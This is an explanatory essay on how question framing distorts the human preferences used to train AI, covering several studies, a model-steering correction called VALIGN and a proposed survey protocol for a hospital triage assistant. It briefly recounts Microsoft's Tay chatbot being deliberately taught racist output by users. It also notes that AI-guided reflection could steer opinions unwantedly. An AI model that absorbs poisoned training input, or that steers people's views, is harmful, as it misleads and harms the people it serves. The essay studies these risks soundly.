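*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which people trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or others would make in a later session. Accepting unfair offers would have earned participants the most, because they would have collected the money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman, Ho and Kool concluded that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

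This conclusion goes further than the result, which counts against calculated self-interest but not against careful moral thought. The experiments treat deliberation as working out how to earn the most, but a person could also think carefully and decide that an AI should not learn to accept unfair treatment.

### Whether the trainers were mistaken

Treiman and colleagues treat people's ordinary behaviour as the baseline and their behaviour when training an AI as a departure from it. This is the right comparison for a developer who wants to predict which offers people will accept in everyday life, because an AI trained on the stricter answers they give during training would predict too many rejections.

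But it may be the wrong comparison for a developer who wants the AI to make fair offers. In an ordinary round, a player offered $2 decides whether she would rather have $2 or nothing. If her answer trains an AI, she also decides what the AI should learn about treating people. She can reasonably accept the money in the first case and reject it in the second. Similarly, a nurse might sometimes let a persistent relative get a patient seen sooner, but refuse when she knows software will copy her.

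People can only make this second decision well if they know what the system will learn. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants how the AI would use their choices, so someone who rejected $2 to make the AI fairer was guessing about the effect. An AI designed to keep as much money as possible might learn from a rejection to raise its offer just enough to be accepted, while one that copied the participant's role would learn to reject low offers.

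Knowing the purpose also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a nurse thinks the assistant should mark 20% of patients as urgent but expects a colleague to say 10%. If the hospital averages their answers, she can get the result she wants by saying 30%, which misreports her opinion. Other people may want to do damage. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its release after Twitter users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages.

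### Which role and purpose to state

When people's answers will set a rule, the hospital should tell them so and explain how the system will use their answers. Concealing the purpose might reduce exaggeration, but people would then answer a question about a single case, and the hospital would use their answers to set a rule without their knowledge.

Choosing which role to give respondents is harder. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* points out that most moral dilemmas put the respondent in the comfortable position of an observer. Having no personal stake helps an observer to be impartial, but she may overlook how the rule would harm the people it affects. The review *Moral Decision Making* proposes showing respondents every perspective before they judge. A patient could then consider the rule both as someone whose psychiatric notes the assistant might read and as someone whose stroke it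 might miss.

If people in different roles still disagree, the mix of roles can decide which side has the majority. Suppose 40% of people who answer as the patient whose records are at issue would let the assistant read all of them, compared with 80% of people who answer as another patient in the queue, who could wait longer if the assistant makes a mistake. Without changing the question, the hospital can get 48% support overall by having four fifths of the sample answer in the first role, or 60% by splitting the sample evenly.

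An organisation that wants a particular answer should therefore not choose the roles alone. Leaving the decision to individual users would not work for shared risks either. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* argues that people who could program their own cars would protect themselves and their families, which would make everyone worse off. It also argues that governments and laws must settle these decisions.

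The queue also involves shared risks, so the hospital needs an accountable body, with patients among its members, to choose the roles before anyone sees the answers. That body should publish the results for each role separately. If majorities in every role support the same rule, the mix of roles doesn't affect which side wins. If the majorities disagree, there is a conflict between groups of patients, which the body must settle.

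## Whether better procedures give answers that hold across frames

Publishing the results for each role or wording shows where answers depend on the frame, but it doesn't reduce that dependence. Researchers have tried to reduce it by asking people for their reasons, training them, having them discuss the question with others, and replacing them with language models. The obvious way to test a remedy is to ask a question in two frames, with and without the remedy, and see whether the gap between the answers shrinks, but few of these remedies have been tested this way.

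### Asking for reasons as well as choices

In spring 2020, 1,376 people told the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân what they wanted from its energy policy. Each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and could write a reason for each option they supported. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) used the answers to estimate how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

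To rank the values from the points alone, the researchers linked a value to an option if at least 20 of the reasons people gave for that option mentioned that value. Each person's score for a value was the total points they gave to the options linked to it. Suppose someone gives 60 points to municipal leadership and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places. The first option is linked to all five values but the second only to cost-effectiveness and nature, so those two values score 100 and the other three score 60. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so this method ranked it first or joint first for everyone, however they divided their points.

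Now suppose she explains her 60 points by writing only that somebody has to take charge. Her reason puts leadership first, although it ranks behind cost and nature on her points. The researchers give priority to the reason, on the philosophical view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide. They cut the links from her first option to cost and nature, whose scores fall to 40, and break the tie among the other three values in favour of leadership, which moves to the top. But cooperation and self-determination, which she never mentioned, now also rank above cost, because the method cuts links only to values that had ranked above leadership.

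Points and reasons gave quite different results across the whole sample. Leadership came at or near the bottom of the average ranking when the researchers used only points, and at the top when they used only reasons. Asking for reasons had produced a second answer that conflicted with the first, and the researchers had to decide which to believe.

To test their methods, they had two evaluators who knew the survey read some people's points and reasons and judge which of two values mattered more to each person. The evaluators answered "I do not know" in 27% of 1,047 comparisons. Where both gave a verdict on the same pair, they agreed only 45% of the time (122 of 269). On those 122 pairs, a method that combined points with reasons matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as points alone did, and reasons alone did almost as well. The evaluators had only the same points and reasons as the method,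 and nobody asked the respondents whether the ranking was right, so the test shows only that the method ranks values roughly as another reader of the same answers would.

Liscio and colleagues also proposed software that would ask follow-up questions of the people whose points and reasons conflicted most, to check that it had interpreted their reasons correctly. They simulated this with labels that annotators had already given to the reasons. They first trained a language model to recognise values in the reasons of a tenth of the respondents, then gave it the correct labels for 39 more people at each step. Choosing the people with the largest conflicts was not substantially better than choosing people at random.

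The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that the estimates depended mainly on how well the model could label reasons, which it learned about equally fast from any sample. The second is that large conflicts between the two rankings were common. The rankings differed by 8 on average, on a measure from 0 to 20 for five values, so a large difference may not have identified the people whose answers would teach the model most.

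The simulated follow-up could correct only how the software had interpreted a reason. It did not ask anyone to reconsider, which might resolve a real conflict. Because everyone saw the same survey, the study can't show whether reasons are less sensitive to framing than choices. Reasons may be no less sensitive, since some of Wu's annotators praised chatbot replies they had rejected minutes earlier.

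The reasons people give still help show what a choice was about. A patient who picks the private assistant "because my ex-husband works at the other clinic" is worried about one clinic, and the hospital could address her concern without restricting access to everyone's records.

### Training respondents or rewriting the question

Two annotators can value the same things and still compare options on different grounds. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to compare options the way an algorithm assumes they do. They used a simple game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. People learned these point values, watched pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

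Suppose one path goes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin, while another goes three moves towards it and collects nothing. The first scores −2 and the second −3. Someone who counts the points so far will prefer the first path, and someone who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the second. Researchers call the first measure partial return and the second regret, meaning how far a path falls short of the best possible decisions. An algorithm designed for people who count points will misinterpret the preferences of someone who judges decisions.

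The researchers tried to move people towards each measure in turn, and compared them with a control group.

| Change | People per group | Towards counting points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's value on the measure | 39 to 43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train people to use the measure | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Train them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
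| Change only the question | 9 | Small shift | No significant shift |

Displaying the values worked even though nobody told people to use them, but it is impractical because a developer would already have to know what people value to calculate them. Training is practical, but people who had learned to calculate regret did not carry the habit into a new game. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to count points, and the researchers suspect they were tired.

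In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The researchers then tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people think about where the vehicle ended up. Answers did not shift detectably in that direction. They moved significantly towards judging decisions instead, which the researchers had not intended.

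These changes may improve measurement or just introduce a new frame. The researchers could check this in the game because they knew what the points were worth. They trained an algorithm on each group's answers and looked at how well the vehicle then drove. The vehicle usually drove well more often with answers given after the changes than with the control group's answers. The exception was training people to count points. Their answers conformed closely to that measure, so a developer who checked only for conformity would have counted the training as a success, but the algorithm learned less well from them than from untrained people's answers. The researchers blame the measure itself, because answers based on it don't always reveal the underlying point values.

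The hospital has no true point values to check against. It also has to treat a question about outcomes and a question about decisions as different questions, not two wordings of the same one. If the assistant sends a man with chest pain straight to a doctor and he turns out to have indigestion, a nurse may approve of the decision and still regret the lost appointment. The hospital should tell her whether to judge the decision or the outcome, because otherwise it would mix answers to two different questions. It should choose the question that fits its purpose, even if answers to the other would suit the learning algorithm better.

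### Discussion and opposing frames

The most direct evidence for a remedy comes from political science. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The emphasis affected what readers thought of the reform. Some of them then discussed it in small groups. The framing effect disappeared in groups that mixed readers of the two articles, but was unchanged in groups where everyone had read the same one.

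Those articles used emphasis framing. Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) tested equivalent descriptions, including Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Framing effects weakened, and often vanished, when people also saw the opposite description or talked with others who had read it.

This seems to conflict with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, in which telling philosophers to consider other descriptions of a case did not help. Reading the other description, or hearing it from someone who finds it persuasive, may do more than an instruction to imagine one. The results could also differ because the studies used different participants or problems.

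Even when discussion removes the gap between answers to two wordings, the shared answer may still be wrong. People may have weighed both sides or given way to a confident speaker. The organiser also decides who joins each group, and so which arguments people hear.

Studies of deliberation on AI questions have measured how discussion changes opinions, not whether the resulting answers hold across frames. In December 2024, vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation project, held a workshop on AI regulation where participants gave their opinions on five statements before and after discussing them. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that discussion changed opinions and brought them closer together, though only 30% of participants changed their view on whether the market should settle AI's effects on industry.

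In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants prepared for a group discussion by reflecting with guidance from an AI system. Over the whole experiment, people in all three conditions moved on average towards opposing facial recognition technology. The distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group shrank most among people who had prepared with the AI. The researchers acknowledge that a change of opinion after guided reflection could come from careful thought or from unwanted steering by the AI.

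Members of a group can come to agree with each other even though their answer still depends on the frame. Suppose groups who read about missed strokes settle on 70% support for sharing records, and groups who read about strangers seeing psychiatric notes settle on 40%. Every group could be more united than before, but there would still be a 30-point framing effect. To detect this, the hospital would have to form some groups whose members had all read the same wording and others whose members had read different wordings, then compare their final answers.

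### Asking a language model instead

A developer might try to avoid framing effects by asking a language model to decide in people's place. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much framing changes models' decisions. They collected 24,070 decisions between two options, covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They then rewrote each in ways meant to preserve the facts. One rewrite retold the story to emphasise a different value, such as safety or free expression. Another stressed the immediate effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other, and the last described one option more vividly.

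Models can change their answers after any rewording, so the researchers also tested plain paraphrases. The table shows how often three small models changed their triage decisions, with the rate for paraphrases in brackets.

| Frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different value | 58.0% (26.4%) | 48.0% (28.3%) | 45.0% (34.0%) |
| Immediate or long-term effects | 78.8% (42.2%) | 56.0% (12.5%) | 55.2% (23.5%) |
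| Vividness | 32.2% (32.8%) | 10.8% (7.0%) | 17.0% (17.8%) |

Vividness changed the decision only slightly more often than a paraphrase did, but the other two frames often changed it. The researchers always aimed the frame against the option the model had first chosen, so the percentages measure how easily a frame can overturn a decision and probably overstate how often one would do so in ordinary use.

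Some of the changes may also be reasonable. In one of the researchers' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which many readers would take as a different post. In an emergency department, an immediate benefit is a better reason to act than one that arrives in months, so a nurse would be right to respond to that difference.

Simple instructions made the models less stable. Without them, the models changed between 22% and 32% of their decisions across all four fields. When the researchers told them to judge objectively, they changed between 51% and 53%, about what coin tosses would produce. Asking the models to reason before they answered also made them less stable.

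The researchers' own correction, called VALIGN, changes the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes from a text before answering. They first ask the model what values it uses to make decisions and extract a direction, *w*, from its internal state at that point. They also compare its states for framed and unframed texts to find the four main directions in which time and vividness frames move it. When the model makes a decision, they prompt it to rely on its core values, add a multiple of *w* to its state *h*, and remove whatever lies along the four framing directions:

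corrected state = (h + αw) − the part of (h + αw) that lies along the framing directions.

If the state had only two numbers, (3, 4), and framing affected only the second, the correction would leave (3, 0). In triage, the correction may also remove some information about real urgency if real urgency shifts the state in the same direction as urgent wording.

| Decisions changed by framing, all fields | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
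|---|---|---|---|
| Without the correction | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| With the correction | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

VALIGN helped all three models, but much of the instability remained. With VALIGN, frames that stressed a different value still changed about 32% of decisions by Mistral and Qwen, compared with about 21% for paraphrases without it. Hwang and colleagues report similar framing effects in larger and closed-source models, and say their correction also works on larger ones.

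A more consistent model is not necessarily a better substitute for patients. VALIGN ties each model's decisions to the model's own description of its values, and those values may differ from what patients want. The most consistent models in Zheng and colleagues' Q-sort study did not closely resemble any human viewpoint.

### A protocol for the triage assistant

No single remedy makes answers reliable across frames, but the hospital can design a survey that shows which answers to rely on. The protocol below synthesizes the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The figures in the example are invented.

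An accountable body that includes patients and nurses writes six questions. Each asks people to choose between two policies and states what is known about the consequences, such as how many more emergencies the assistant caught in last year's cases when it could read outside records. Each question has two wordings with the same facts, one opening with the emergencies the assistant catches and the other with those it misses. Before answering, everyone reads a short case for each policy, written by its supporters.

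Respondents can choose either policy, "both are equally acceptable" or "no view". The hospital reports the last two separately and doesn't count "no view" as opposition, unlike the scoring in Collective Constitutional AI, which in effect counted a pass as opposition.

| Step | What each person does | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Says whether the assistant may ever use a patient's age, and whether it may ever read psychiatric notes | 2 |
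| Choices | Answers the six questions, all in one randomly chosen wording | 6 |
| Repeat, two weeks later | Answers two of the six again, unchanged | 2 |
| Other wording, same day as the repeat | Answers another two in the other wording | 2 |
| Other format, same day as the repeat | Rates both policies in the last two questions from 0 to 100 | 4 |
| Conflicts | Sees up to two of her own conflicting answers and says which she stands by, and why | Up to 2 |

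Each person answers at most 18 questions, compared with 8 in a survey that stops after the choices. Some respondents will also drop out before the second session, and the hospital should check whether their first-session answers differed from those of the people who returned.

In the second session, two weeks after the first, the computer randomly chooses which questions each person sees unchanged, which are reworded and which ask for a rating. If 600 patients complete both sessions, each question gets 300 answers in each wording in the first session and about 200 answers of each type in the second. The hospital can then compare how often people change their answers when the question stays the same, when its wording changes and when its format changes.

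Suppose one question is whether the assistant should read outside records automatically or ask each patient for permission. In the first session, 64% choose automatic reading when the wording opens with missed emergencies, and 46% choose it under the other wording. With groups of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 8 points. Two weeks later, 18% of those who see the same wording change their answer, compared with 33% of those who see the other wording. Answers therefore often change even when the wording stays the same, but a different wording makes changes more frequent and reverses the majority.

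The body publishes a rule for this situation before the survey begins. A policy wins only if it leads in both wordings and in the ratings, each time by more than chance would explain, and at most a third of people have no view. A policy would pass if it got 71% and 66% in the two wordings and 68% of the raters rated it higher. Automatic reading doesn't pass, so the survey doesn't settle that question.

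Under the rule, the assistant then asks each patient about matters patients can decide for themselves, such as their own records. Where patients share the consequences, as in the queue, the nurses' current practice continues until the body decides and publishes its reasons. If the engineers need a numerical weight, they build one version of the assistant from the choices and another from the ratings, and run both on last year's patients. If many patients' places in the queue differ between the two versions, the hospital uses neither weight.

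These fallbacks are not neutral. Asking every patient for permission favours autonomy and will probably cause the assistant to miss some emergencies, while keeping the current practice favours whoever does well under it. The body has to choose and defend the fallbacks before it sees any answers, because afterwards its members will know which side each fallback helps.
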